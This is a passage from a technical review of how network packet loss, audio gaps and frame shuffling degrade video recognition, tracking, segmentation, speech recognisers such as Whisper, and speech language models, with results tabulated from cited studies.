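Real connections often have loss rates between the 1% and 10% that Chang and Fu tested. *AutoRec* (2025), a study of live streaming, reports an average loss rate of 3.78% in both Brazil and Japan, and a rate that varied between 2% and 5% over 24 hours. These figures count losses before the service resends anything, but according to the same logs, resent packets are often lost too. Chang and Fu tested no rate between 1% and 10% on its own, although accuracy on Kinetics fell by more than half between those rates. It is therefore hard to tell from their curve whether 4% loss would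 be a minor or a serious problem for such a model.

### Why the tasks differ

A bad connection can smear the picture or cut off the end of a clip, and which matters more depends on the model's task. Chang and Fu tested the effect of cut-off clips separately by streaming only the beginning of each clip. The next table compares TSN's accuracy on the first 0.2 seconds with its accuracy on full clips with 10% of packets lost.

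| Videos | Full clip, no loss | First 0.2 seconds only | Full clip, 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF101 | 80.3 | 74.3 | 50.7 |
| Kinetics-400 sample | 67.2 | 55.0 | 24.5 |
| HMDB51 | 59.3 | 46.3 | 35.4 |
| Something-Something V2 sample | 35.5 | 11.8 | 20.0 |

TSN can label most UCF101 clips from a fifth of a second of video. It can hardly be using the movement, so it must be relying on the setting, the equipment and people's posture. Smears obscure these, and 10% packet loss lowers its accuracy by five times as many points as losing nearly the whole clip. On Something-Something V2, truncation does more harm than packet loss, because the labels describe what a hand does to an object, such as moving it to the left, and the first few frames cannot show where the object ends up. A smeared video of the whole movement still contains some of that information.

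The same contrast appears between models. TSM (Temporal Shift Module) passes information between neighbouring frames, which helps it score 57.0% on clean Something-Something clips, against 34.4% for TSN. On the worst emulated link, with 4.77% loss and very low bandwidth, TSM scored 6.5% and TSN 9.7%. TSM, which had benefited more from movement, lost more accuracy when hardly any movement arrived. These scores overstate how well both models handle that link, because they cover only clips that stayed readable on every link, at most 28% of the collection. Streaming over the worst link left 16,310 of the 24,777 clips missing.

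A link can also do great harm when its packet loss is set to zero. One of the six links, which imitated a 2.64 megabit-per-second mobile connection from Mexico to a data centre in California, had no packet loss configured. It cut the median HMDB51 clip from 2.67 seconds to 0.03 seconds, a single frame, and the score of a small recognition model, 3D-ResNet18, fell from 64.8% to 37.7%. The same model scored 43.3% on the link with 4.77% loss, where the median clip kept 0.60 seconds.

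A tracking model has to give an object's position in every frame. If a smear covers the object for half a second, the tracker may start following something else and continue after the picture recovers. Four trackers scored 58 to 62 over a clean link, 40 to 42 over the Mexican mobile link and 24 to 29 over the worst link. Packets may still have been lost on the mobile link even though its loss rate was set to zero, because Chang and Fu saw colour smears in these videos, and an overflowing queue discards packets regardless of that setting.

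Shortening the clips also raises tracking scores at more ordinary lengths than the 0.2 seconds described earlier. PrDIMP scored 72.4 on the first two seconds of each streamed video and 70.5 on the full original files, but on a street camera the missing seconds might contain the event that mattered.

Segmentation fell the most on the worst link. A model called STM dropped from 96.3 to 14.0, and the DINO model from 81.7 to 12.8. Segmentation is demanding because a smear can move an object's edge even when the object remains recognisable. But the comparison between links uses only one clip, "parkour", because no other clip stayed readable. Chang and Fu used the same set of readable videos when they varied the loss rate, so the segmentation row in the first table apparently comes from that clip too. It shows that loss can ruin an outline, but one clip is not enough to tell how much accuracy segmentation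 models typically lose at loss rates of 1% or 10%. The tracking and recognition curves are much better supported. Captioning scores fell less than any of these, although many individual captions changed.

### Larger models and other designs

On Kinetics-400, Chang and Fu ran six model designs, each with 50 layers, over the worst link.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Worst link | Relative robustness |
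|---|---|---|---|
| TSN | 69.4 | 23.4 | 0.34 |
| TSM | 70.4 | 26.3 | 0.37 |
| 3D-ResNet | 60.0 | 20.3 | 0.34 |
| I3D | 72.9 | 25.7 | 0.35 |
| SlowFast | 75.0 | 27.3 | 0.36 |
| IR-CSN | 78.4 | 33.6 | 0.43 |

Five of the six models kept between 34% and 37% of their accuracy, although they handle time very differently. TSN classifies frames one by one, while 3D-ResNet processes blocks of consecutive frames together, and both kept the same share. IR-CSN was the most accurate on both clean and damaged video. SlowFast was the second most accurate on clean clips but hardly more robust than the rest, so a more accurate model is not necessarily a more robust one.

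Adding layers to 3D-ResNet did little to protect it from packet loss either. Going from 18 to 101 layers raised its clean accuracy from 53.5% to 61.2%, but its accuracy on the worst link rose only from 17.4% to 20.1%. A 34-layer version did slightly better on that link, at 20.5%. All the versions kept about a third of their clean accuracy, so the largest lost the most percentage points.

Results on Mini Kinetics-C, a test set published by Yi and colleagues in 2021, suggest the opposite. The set includes bit errors as well as packet loss, and a companion set, Mini SSV2-C, applies the same treatment to Something-Something clips. Yi and colleagues found that robustness rose with model size and the amount of computation, and that transformers, which compare all parts of the input with one another, were more robust than convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbouring patches. The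 disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Yi and colleagues averaged over all 12 kinds of damage, whereas Chang and Fu varied size within one family of convolutional networks on one very bad link. Chang and Fu also ran no transformer on the recognition task, so transformers may still handle packet loss better.

The loss rate alone doesn't explain the harm on the worst link. TSN scored 23.4% on that link at 4.77% loss, slightly less than the 24.5% it scored at 10% loss on an otherwise clean link. The worst link's low bandwidth had cut the median Kinetics clip from 10 seconds to under six, and its queue held only 14 packets, so the link probably dropped more packets than its setting implied. A wired link between South Korea and China with 0.06% loss lowered TSN's score by less than one point.

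Adding a constant delay of 100 milliseconds lowered 3D-ResNet18's accuracy on HMDB51 from 64.8% to 55.5%. This suggests a problem with the set-up, because a constant delay should not change the pixels of a video that a model processes afterwards. Chang and Fu call their findings on delay inconclusive, and the streaming software may have dropped frames while the connection started up. Differences of a few points between their links therefore deserve little weight, but the collapse at 10% loss is far too large to explain this way.

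### When the file will not decode

All of these models depend on a decoder, and if it fails, the design of the model no longer matters. *Bitstream Action Recognition is Byte Modeling* shows this with still photographs of people performing one of 40 actions. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, labelled 87.6% of the intact JPEG files correctly, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, labelled 83.3%. At the lightest level of damage, which altered or deleted about 12% of the bytes, ConvNeXt-Tiny scored 0.02% and ViT-B/16 scored zero. The decoder could open only about one file in a hundred, and each unopened file counted as an error, so both models scored well below the 2.5% expected from guessing.

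However, much of the information had survived. ByteFormer, a model that reads a file's bytes directly, without a decoder, scored 61.3% on intact files and 53.4% on the same damaged files.

This result is a poor guide to what happens in a video call. Scattering damage over 12% of a file's bytes is far more destructive than dropping 1% of packets, because a JPEG decoder loses its place at the first bad byte and misreads what comes after, whereas video streams contain regular points at which a decoder can start again. The missing clips in the 2022 study suggested that some of the worst failures happen before the model receives anything, and this result confirms that with more recent image models.

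### Driving and drone video

*Guess and Send* (Gong, Chu and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest thing to a repeat of the 2022 segmentation test. It sent driving video from KITTI and drone video from VisDrone over a simulated radio link. The receiver decoded the H.264 stream and passed the frames to DINOv2, the successor to the encoder in the older test. In both tests, the model is given the objects' outlines in the first frame and tracks them by matching image features from frame to frame. The newer test used 80 driving clips of 3.2 seconds each, so its results are much more reliable than those from a single clip.

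Gong and colleagues set the strength of the radio signal instead of a loss rate. Each video packet held 384 bytes and was sent as a block with its own error-correcting bits. With the strongest error correction available, about 7% of blocks failed when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, 52% when the two were equally strong, and 90% when the signal was about a third as strong as the noise. The tighter of their two data budgets works out to about 490 kilobits per second, including the error-correcting bits.

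With that budget and reliable delivery, the better of the two video codecs tested scored about 55 on the driving clips. H.264 scored 36.2 when at least half the blocks failed and 30.8 when at least 90% did. On drone video, H.264 scored 34.1 and 27.7 in the same two cases, but the annotators had marked objects in that video only with boxes, which served as rough outlines.

H.264 scored 36 points with about half the data missing, compared with 55 for reliable video, but part of each score needs no video after the start. If a receiver gets nothing after the start and keeps using what it has, it still scores 22.8, since many objects barely move within three seconds. Reliable video adds about 32 points to that baseline, and half-lost video adds about 13. By this measure, H.264 kept roughly two fifths of the benefit of video at 52% loss, and a quarter at 90%.

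Even so, this decline is much gentler than the older curve, where the DINO model fell to 7.1 at 20% loss. The newer encoder is unlikely to be the main reason. Gong and colleagues tried several ways of refreshing the picture and several levels of error protection, and reported the H.264 version that did best at each signal strength, whereas the 2022 test used a single clip and a fixed streaming set-up. Frequent refreshes stop errors from propagating for long. The comparison suggests that how a sender encodes video can matter at least as much as the choice of model, although nobody has varied the two separately in one experiment. The newer result also comes from a paper promoting a rival method of transmission, but picking the best H.264 settings each time makes it a fairly generous test of the codec.

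Neither experiment covers burst loss. The emulator in the 2022 study drops packets independently, and the simulated radio channel in the other changes independently from one block to the next. A car that passes behind a building loses many packets in a row, which could leave the model without usable video for a second or more.

The evidence on remote driving, in which a person steers a vehicle from a control room, covers picture quality but not recognition scores. *SEG-JPEG* (2026) describes tests of H.264 video at 500 kilobits per second over a poor 4G connection. Once the vehicle moved, tearing and blocky patches made the video unusable. In one example, the remains of a pedestrian from an earlier frame linger in the picture while distortion obscures the people crossing the road. Chang and Fu produced the same keyframe-and-difference damage in the laboratory, but here it occurred on a real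 mobile network. Most of the H.264 picture looked closer to the original than the rival method's did, but the damage fell on the moving people. The video was judged by eye, and the damage came from too little capacity rather than a measured loss rate, so the tests support the older explanation of how smears arise but don't quantify the effect.

On 5G, packet loss may matter less than delay. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) recorded camera and laser-scanner data on a 1,086-mile drive, then streamed the recordings over commercial networks from a moving car in Minneapolis. A 5G radio resends blocks that arrive damaged, so transmission errors delay the data. When the share of damaged blocks fell from above 10% to below 5%, the delay of a video frame fell by about 36%. Switching between antennas raised the delay by up to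 85%. A single camera needs about 8 megabits per second, and the network they mainly used averaged 78 for uploads, so the obstacle for one camera was usually the occasional very late frame rather than a lack of capacity.

According to figures cited by Fezeu and colleagues, a person can generally steer remotely with a delay of up to 100 milliseconds, but steering becomes nearly impossible at 500 milliseconds. A car moving at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 7 metres in 500. A detector on the receiving end could therefore find every pedestrian in a flawless frame and still place them metres from their current position relative to the car. The Minneapolis study focused on delay and picture quality, so it does not show what a detection model would have missed.

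### Vehicles that share what they detect

Vehicles can also send one another their sensor output, so that one car can detect a cyclist hidden behind another. Many of these systems send features, which are numbers that a model has computed from a camera image or laser scan. Packet loss therefore leaves gaps in those numbers rather than smearing an H.264 picture.

*CooperScene* (2026), a benchmark for such cooperation, includes measurements of C-V2X, the radio standard that lets vehicles communicate directly. Detection was less accurate over that link than over an unlimited one, even where the link had enough capacity for the data. Loss and delay fluctuated constantly as vehicles moved and competed for the channel. The comparison does not separate the effects of loss and delay, so the harm could come mainly from delay, which makes vehicles combine views of slightly different moments. The result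 still agrees with the older finding that bandwidth and loss are separate problems and that solving one does not solve the other.

*LR-V2X* (2026) tests detection with 90% of packets lost. In one scene, a receiver that filled the gaps with a method called CodeFilling missed a vehicle, while the paper's own method, which rebuilds features around likely objects, detected it. As with the driving video, the outcome depended on how the receiver filled the gaps. A single chosen scene illustrates how a lost object might be recovered, but not how often.

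Packet loss can also delay a decision when a model is allowed to wait for more data. In *Utility-Aware Progressive Inference over UDP Packet Blocks for Emergency Communications* (2026), the receiver decides as soon as a rule indicates that enough blocks have arrived. When the loss rate rose from 0% to 10%, a simple rule that waited for the answer to stop changing needed 13% more received blocks, while a rule that estimated the value of further data needed 5% more. In an emergency, the extra wait is part of the harm, and accuracy alone doesn't measure it.

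### Current video models

No one appears to have published a curve of accuracy against packet loss rate, like the 2022 one, for an action recognition model from 2025 or 2026. DINOv2, which was used in the driving and drone tests, is a 2023 image encoder that processes one frame at a time. In the 3GPP tests that Bouazizi examined, a recent model did face packet loss, but it was scored on multiple-choice questions about video. There seems to be no comparable test on surveillance footage, even though fixed cameras on cheap wireless links are an obvious case for one.

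Some recent work on robust encoders mentions packet loss but does not simulate lost packets. *RobustFormer* (2026), which trains an encoder to withstand noise, represents packet loss as gaps in the frames, and also includes salt-and-pepper noise and tampering. Like other tests that blank out parts of decoded frames, this leaves out error propagation.

Current models might do better, because they have trained on far more web video, some of it presumably damaged in transmission, and because many are transformers, which did better in the 2021 tests. They might also do no better, because the 2022 models differed by 18 points in clean accuracy, yet most kept about a third of their clean accuracy on the worst link. If that pattern has held, a model that scores 90% on clean clips would score around 30% on that link. This estimate extrapolates from six designs on one link, and running a current model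 on the same damaged clips would be an easy way to check it.

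## How does packet loss change what a speech recogniser writes?

A large speech recogniser can lose a good deal of sound without losing many words, if the gaps are short. With a tenth of the sound blanked out, the large-v2 version of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, made at most 1.3 more errors per hundred words in any of four languages. The much smaller "base" version made at least a third more errors than it did with the full sound. With half the sound gone, the base version added so many wrong words that its errors outnumbered the words actually spoken in three of the four languages.

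### What a gap does inside a recogniser

Whisper has two parts. An encoder turns the spectrogram into numbers that describe the sound at each moment, using the sound before and after it as context. A decoder then writes the text piece by piece, choosing each piece from the encoder's output and the text so far. The decoder learns in training which words tend to follow which, so it also works as a language model, a predictor of likely text. Older recognisers used separate components to analyse the sound and predict the text. In both designs, the output depends on both the sound and which words are likely, and when lost packets leave a gap in the audio, the likely words have more influence.

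Suppose someone says "we sold fifteen units". With the sound intact, the end of the number might favour "fifteen" over "fifty" by 100 to 1. If "fifty" is twice as likely in such a sentence, the combined odds for "fifteen" are

100 × ½ = 50, or 50 to 1.

If a gap removes the end of the number, the sound favours neither word, and the odds for "fifteen" are

1 × ½ = ½, or 2 to 1 in favour of "fifty".

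These invented figures show why missing sound often produces a sensible sentence with the wrong word in it. If the gap removes a whole word, the most likely result is a deletion. "We do not recommend it" still reads well without "not", so the sentence gives neither the recogniser nor a reader any sign of the loss.

The length of the gap therefore matters a great deal. At 150 words a minute, a word takes 400 milliseconds on average, including pauses, and a speech sound often lasts 50 to 150 milliseconds. The next table gives a rough guide.

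| Gap | What it removes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ms (one packet) | Part of one sound | Usually no change |
| 60–100 ms | A consonant or short vowel | A similar word, such as "can" for "can't" |
| 200 ms | A syllable or a short word | A wrong or missing word |
| 400 ms to 1 second | One to three words | Missing words, or a guess from context |
| Several seconds | A phrase or sentence | Missing text, sometimes invented text |

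### Whisper with silent gaps

*Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network* provides the most useful measurements. Dissen, Yonash and colleagues tested two unmodified versions of Whisper as a baseline for their own repair method. The base version has 74 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and large-v2 has 1,550 million. The researchers took recordings from FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages, and replaced randomly chosen stretches of speech with zeros. They told Whisper which language to expect. The table gives the WER in percent for two of the four languages they tested.

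| Sound missing | Base, French | Base, Spanish | Large-v2, French | Large-v2, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| 5% | 29.1 | 12.7 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| 10% | 33.8 | 15.8 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 48.6 | 24.7 | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 69.5 | 38.3 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| 40% | 104.9 | 57.2 | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 126.7 | 89.2 | 48.3 | 12.7 |
| 60% | 124.6 | 127.9 | 71.7 | 26.6 |

The base version becomes less accurate from the first few percent of loss, and its error rate in French roughly doubles by 20%. Large-v2's error rate barely changes up to 10% loss and rises quickly only after 20% or 30%. The pattern is the same for German, Russian, and English spoken by native speakers of Mandarin. Large-v2 transcribed French more accurately with 30% of the sound missing than the base version did with none missing.

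Large-v2 must be recovering many damaged words. If the 20% of missing sound had fallen in gaps long enough to remove whole words, about 20% of the words would have been lost, but the French error rate rose by only 3.1 percentage points. In Spanish, losing half the sound added nine points to the error rate. Some of the missing sound will have fallen in pauses, but most of the damaged words evidently kept enough sound, or had enough context around them, for the recogniser to identify them.

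In the video results, by contrast, adding layers to an action recognition model did little for its robustness. A larger speech recogniser probably gains more because language is predictable. Half a word and the words around it often leave only one candidate, whereas there are no comparable rules for filling in a smeared picture. The two Whisper versions also differ in accuracy on clean audio, so the table can't show whether the larger one does better by recognising sounds or by predicting missing words.

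The gaps in these tests varied in length, but the paper does not give their distribution, so the table doesn't show how large-v2 would handle 20% loss made up entirely of 400-millisecond bursts. The researchers also filled every gap with zeros, whereas a call receiver would normally apply some concealment. They ran both versions on the recordings from the challenge by Diener and colleagues, which use loss timings from real Teams calls. With zeros again in the gaps, the WER was 24.0% for the base version and 15.4% for large-v2. Without a result for the undamaged recordings, those figures don't show how much of the error came from loss.

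### More errors than words

Only inserted words can push the WER past 100%, because a recogniser can substitute or delete each spoken word just once. The smallest possible number of insertions per hundred spoken words is

WER − 100.

At 50% loss in French, the base version's WER was 126.7%, so it inserted at least 27 words for every hundred spoken. In German, its WER was 141.2%, so it inserted at least 41. The true numbers are probably higher, because the recogniser must have got some words right. An empty transcript would have scored 100%. Dissen and colleagues give only total error rates, so we can't tell whether the extra words were short fragments, fluent sentences or repetitions.

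Other work on Whisper suggests that repetition accounts for many of the words it adds that nobody said. The decoder chooses each word partly from the text it has already written, so once a phrase has appeared twice, a third copy becomes more likely, and the loop can continue when there is little sound to guide the decoder. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) added noises before and after short recordings that Whisper large-v3 could transcribe perfectly. The speech was unchanged, but the word error rate (WER) was 104.8%. It fell to 17.1% when they deleted loops and a list of stock phrases from the transcripts.

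A few transcripts filled with repeated text can greatly raise the average WER. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, measured a WER of 60.7% for a Malay version of Whisper on real Malaysian speech. Excluding the roughly 1% of clips whose output repeated itself six or more times in a row lowered the WER to 33.9%. The base version's curve above 40% loss may have a similar explanation, with some clips transcribed tolerably and others filled with one repeated phrase.

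### Text written over silence

Researchers call text with no basis in the sound a hallucination. Whisper is prone to hallucination because, according to Zolkepli, its decoder is a language model that relies on its own predictions when the sound provides little information. On 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 61.9% and only a full stop for the rest. Barański and colleagues ran the same version on 301,317 recordings of non-speech noises and silence, and it wrote text for 40.3% of them.

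The invented text is mostly familiar phrases. In that larger test, "thank you" made up about a quarter of it and "thanks for watching" another tenth. Barański and colleagues attribute such phrases to Whisper's training on video subtitles. Someone reading a meeting transcript can easily spot "thanks for watching" as an error but could mistake "thank you" or "okay" for something a participant said.

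Neither study directly tested how likely this is in a gap caused by lost packets, because neither cut holes in the middle of speech. But Barański and colleagues did vary the length of the noise they placed around the speech.

| Length of added noise | Transcripts with loops or stock phrases |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.3% |
| 10 seconds | 11.9% |
| 20 seconds | 27.8% |
| 30 seconds | 44.5% |

Added silence had much the same effect as noise. Averaged over the different lengths, 17.1% of transcripts contained loops or stock phrases. Most network gaps last well under a second, so a single gap seems unlikely to make the recogniser invent text in a long recording with plenty of speech around it. The risk is much higher if a connection drops out for 20 seconds while the app keeps feeding silence to the recogniser.

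A short gap can also make a recogniser invent text if the software cuts the sound into small pieces first. When Barański and colleagues gave Whisper one-second clips without speech, it wrote text for 52.1% of them. That figure counts any words, while the table counts only loops and listed phrases, so the two are not directly comparable. But the difference is large enough to suggest that a silent second is much less likely to produce invented text next to intelligible speech than alone. A live captioning service that processes sound in short pieces could cut a piece that falls entirely within a gap.

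Real speech with natural pauses provides some evidence of how gaps affect a recogniser. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often causes long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and 38% of these invented passages were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence. Invented passages were more common for speakers with longer pauses. Packet loss would add pauses to anyone's speech, although usually shorter ones.

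Software around the recogniser can prevent some of these errors, but it can also introduce others. A voice activity detector is a small model that judges whether sound contains speech, and an app can use one to discard everything else. Silero, a popular detector, cut the 104.8% WER in the experiment with added noises to 8.0%. But Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, found that the same detector raised Whisper's WER on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%, because it discarded speech along with the silence. The whispered test had only 16 recordings from one speaker, but the effect was large enough to leave little doubt about its direction. The detector might also discard speech that a bad connection has made faint and choppy, and the transcript would then be missing those words as well as any the network lost.

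Training a recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can have a similar drawback. The Malay version of Whisper that produced the long loops wrote words for 16.7% of the room-tone clips, against 61.9% for large-v3. But it also recovered fewer of the short phrases that were actually spoken, 41.1% against 69.8%. In Zolkepli's comparison of five versions, those that wrote words for fewer room-tone clips generally missed more real speech.

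Other recogniser designs may be less likely to produce fluent but false text when they fail. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two recognisers that tie their output more closely to successive moments of sound than Whisper does. They bypassed the last block of each encoder, which left the rest of the system without properly processed sound. The output was garbled or repetitive, and none of the 354 transcripts they judged was a fluent fabrication. Garbled text is no more accurate, but a reader can at least see that something went wrong. The experiment altered the model rather than the sound, so it is only weak evidence of what a long gap in the audio would do.

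### From spoken digits to telephone calls

Missing speech was a practical problem long before Whisper. Around 2000, phones had too little computing power to recognise speech, and compressing the sound for a mobile link made it harder for a server to recognise. Engineers therefore developed distributed speech recognition, in which the phone computes the features the recogniser needs and sends only those. The European standard that Tan and colleagues describe needed only 4.8 kilobits per second. It avoided the damage from speech codecs, but a lost packet still left some features missing.

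In a 2001 test on a standard collection of spoken digits, losing half the packets in bursts cut accuracy from 99% to 57%, almost as large a drop as if half the digits had been removed. Large-v2 did far better on Spanish sentences at the same loss rate. Twenty years of progress partly explain this, and the lengths of the gaps probably differed too, but digits are also harder because any digit can follow any other, so context doesn't help. The same is true of telephone numbers, booking codes and unfamiliar names, so a recogniser that does well on whole sentences may still get them wrong when packets go missing.

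Early work also showed that the packet loss rate does not always predict the WER. Tan and colleagues report a 2003 experiment in which Mayorga and colleagues compared simulated losses with real transmissions. The WER closely tracked the packet loss rate in simulation but not over real networks. Bursts probably vary more in length and position on real calls than in a simulation that generates losses by one fixed rule, which may explain the difference.

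*A Study of Data Augmentation for ASR Robustness* (2022) examined the effect of burst length on a recogniser tested on Spanish telephone conversations. The researchers silenced between 5% and 20% of the sound, either in scattered 20-millisecond pieces or in bursts of 60 milliseconds, and then retrained the recogniser on damaged speech. With scattered losses of 5% or 10%, the retrained version came close to its result on undamaged calls. With more frequent losses, or with bursts, its WER remained clearly higher, by about seven percentage points in the worst case. Heavy compression raised the retrained recogniser's WER by only one or two points. A recogniser can learn to interpret compressed speech because all the sounds are still present in coarser form, but training can't restore a consonant lost in transmission.

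By contrast, automatically estimated listener ratings were worse for the scattered losses than for the bursts. At the same loss rate, scattered losses cause three times as many interruptions, which are unpleasant to hear, but each one is usually too short to hide a sound. *UniPASE* (2026), a study of a speech repair model, also found that the share of packets lost affected sound quality more than the length of the longest burst did.

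The other 2022 study, *Performance evaluation of automatic speech recognition systems on integrated noise-network distorted speech*, covered internet calls. Kumalija and Nakamoto (2022) sent noisy recordings through a network emulator and transcribed them with DeepSpeech, an open recogniser from Mozilla. They report that WER stayed steady up to 10% packet loss and rose proportionally beyond it. But they tested no loss rate between zero and 10%, so the steady result up to 10% is based on only those two rates, and all the recordings came from the same 30 sentences.

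Their results on noise and delay are more informative. When the background noise was as loud as the speech, it largely determined the WER, and packet loss made little further difference. Packet loss did more harm to otherwise clear recordings. Variation in delay also raised the WER once it exceeded a fifth of the average delay, even when no packets were lost. The set-up had no jitter buffer, which probably explains why timing alone did so much damage.

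### Recognisers and speech models from 2025 and 2026

We found no WER curve like Whisper's for a recogniser released in 2025 or 2026. *UniPASE* reports WER by loss rate and burst length, but uses it to score its repaired speech. The Whisper figures still matter in practice because Whisper is widely used. Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month, eight times as many as for its nearest open rival, although Dissen and colleagues tested the older large-v2.

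Two recognisers with similar accuracy on clear recordings can perform very differently on difficult ones, so results for one system may not carry over to another. In a comparison of eleven current recognisers by Mansoor and colleagues, Zoom's recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same WER on quiet English, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English they scored 34.7% and 8.8%, and nearly all the difference came from words that Zoom's system left out. Whispering weakens speech without removing parts of it, so the comparison does not directly measure the effect of packet loss.

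Researchers have done more work on speech language models, which answer spoken questions directly instead of producing a transcript. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VocalBench*, included 500 recordings with packet loss in a test of 12 such models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TELEVAL*, tested another dozen on Chinese questions with 11 kinds of audio problem, including packet loss. Averaged across the harshest setting for each problem, the share of correct answers ranged from 10.7% for SpeechGPT-2.0-preview to 57.0% for MiMo-Audio. GPT-4o-Audio, which came first on general knowledge, came seventh here. The average also covers echo, background voices and other problems, so it ranks the models on poor audio in general rather than packet loss alone.

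Scoring answers also hides some of the damage that a transcript would reveal. A model asked "Which is the longest river in South America?" can lose "which is the" and still reply correctly, but if it loses "South", it may correctly answer a different question.

A speech model could avoid some of these mistakes by detecting that sound was missing and asking the speaker to repeat it. *MRMAD* (2026) tests whether such models can detect damage, including packets replaced with zeros. Nearly all of them did worst at ranking several damaged clips by severity. Some models also report speech where there is none. *MECAT* (2025) tested a range of models on two clips with no discernible speech. MiMo-Audio described a man saying "Thank you" in one of them, which is similar to Whisper's most common hallucination, and a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni reported speech in both. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly reported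 none. Two clips are too few to establish how often any of these models makes this mistake.

### Emotion in broken speech

Call centres also use software that estimates a speaker's emotion, and this may tolerate gaps better than transcription does. Mohamed and Schuller (2020), in *I have vxxx bxx connexxxn!*, tested a model that rates five times a second how aroused and how positive a speaker sounds. The score is 1 when the model's ratings exactly match those of human annotators, and it drops if the two sets of ratings rise and fall differently or are at different levels. On undamaged speech the model scored 0.79 for arousal and 0.53 for positivity.

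An emotion recognition model trained only on undamaged speech did about as well as models trained on similar losses when fewer than half the frames were missing, but did worse than them when more than half were missing. A likely reason it tolerated the smaller losses is that emotion usually shows in pitch, loudness and pace over several seconds, so the remaining speech still conveys it, whereas a missing word such as "not" leaves no trace in the rest of the speech.

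The test was lenient, however, because the researchers cut out the missing frames, joined up the rest, and removed the annotators' ratings for the same moments. If a speaker expressed an emotion only during a gap, as in a brief outburst, missing it would not lower the model's score.

### When the recogniser can also see the speaker

Some recognisers use lip movements as well as sound, which can help them tell a dropout from a pause when the sound alone leaves this unclear. *Read My Lips* (2026) treats a stretch as a gap if the sound contains no speech while the mouth keeps moving. At the settings its researchers chose, this method raised a false alarm in 4.0% of validation cases, compared with 9.1% for a detector that used only sound. On other undamaged recordings, it wrongly reported a gap in 2.7% of excerpts from one collection and 9.2% from another. With this information, a recogniser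 could mark a passage as missing instead of writing nothing or inventing a phrase.

On a poor connection the picture may well fail first, because video needs many more packets than speech. An audio-visual recogniser should then be able to fall back on the sound, but it has to detect that the video has failed. Blank frames are easy to detect, but a frozen picture shows a still mouth while the speaker is talking, which the recogniser could treat as evidence against words that are clearly audible. The fair comparison is with a recogniser that uses only sound. If the audio-visual one makes more errors on the same speech, the damaged video is doing harm and the system would do better to ignore it.

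## What if frames are missing or in the wrong order?

Some frames may be missing, repeated or late even when every picture is clear. Researchers imitate these faults by rearranging decoded frames, and some also shuffle or reverse whole clips. Many models are barely affected. Much of that stability comes from test questions that do not depend on the order of events. When the answer does depend on the order, many models still give the same answer after a shuffle, though the best recent ones change theirs more often.

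### Why the change often makes no difference

If a ten-second clip of 300 frames loses 60 at random, a model that takes eight evenly spaced frames from the remaining 240 gets almost the same eight moments as before, most of them shifted by about a tenth of a second. But if the 60 missing frames are consecutive, which is called burst loss, the clip has a two-second gap that may contain an entire short action. Tests that drop scattered frames are therefore of little use for predicting how a model handles burst loss.

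Some shuffling is just as mild. Schiappa and colleagues shuffled frames within groups of 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. At 30 frames per second, shuffling within groups of four moves each frame by at most a tenth of a second. A group of 64 lasts just over two seconds, so shuffling it can put the end of a movement before its beginning.

Most questions also need few frames. *INFACT* (Yang, Min and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 9,800 questions about videos, tested models on between 2 and 32 frames from each of 500 videos. Accuracy levelled off quickly, with most of the improvement reached by 16 frames. Some questions, such as what colour a boy's T-shirt is, need only one frame that shows him clearly.

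### Opening and closing a door

A clip of a door opening, played backwards, shows a door closing. Both clips contain the same frames, so a model that averages its frames without regard to order must give both the same answer. *RESUME* (2026), a study of efficient video language models, confirmed this with features from two existing models. When the features were averaged, reversing a clip did not change the score at all, but a simple classifier that weighted the same features by time changed its top choice on 75% to 86% of clips when they were reversed.

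*ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for labels that require order. If clips with two different labels contain the same unordered collections of frames equally often, a model that ignores order can do no better than always choosing the more common label. With equal numbers of opening and closing clips, that limits accuracy to 50%. The next table compares a model that ignores order with one that uses it perfectly, assuming that each closing clip is an opening clip in reverse.

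| | Intact | Shuffled at random | Reversed, with the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores order | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses order perfectly | 100% | 50% | 0% |

On the reversed clips, the model that ignores order has a relative robustness of 1, and the better model has a score of 0. Yet the better model is right every time, because a reversed clip of a door opening shows a door closing. Giving the same answer as before is good only if the correct answer hasn't changed.

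Opening and closing a door are easier to tell apart when frames are missing than when they are shuffled. One frame of the closed door followed by one of the open door is enough to show that it opened. If the picture freezes with the door half open, the earlier frames still show which way it was moving. The direction can't be determined only when all the remaining frames show the door in the same position, as they may after temporal truncation.

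Missing frames can also change how fast something seems to move. For example, ten frames taken at equal intervals might show a car that moves one metre between each. If the seventh and ninth frames are missing and the rest are treated as equally spaced, the car seems to move two metres in each of the last two steps. A model that does not receive the original frame times could conclude that the car sped up.

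### Action recognition

Schiappa and colleagues skipped, reversed, shuffled and froze frames at five levels of severity. The table shows relative robustness, averaged over all these tests, for the four models they ran on both Kinetics-400 and Something-Something V2.

| Model | Kinetics-400 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| SlowFast | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| X3D | 0.94 | 0.61 |
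| TimeSformer | 0.94 | 0.78 |

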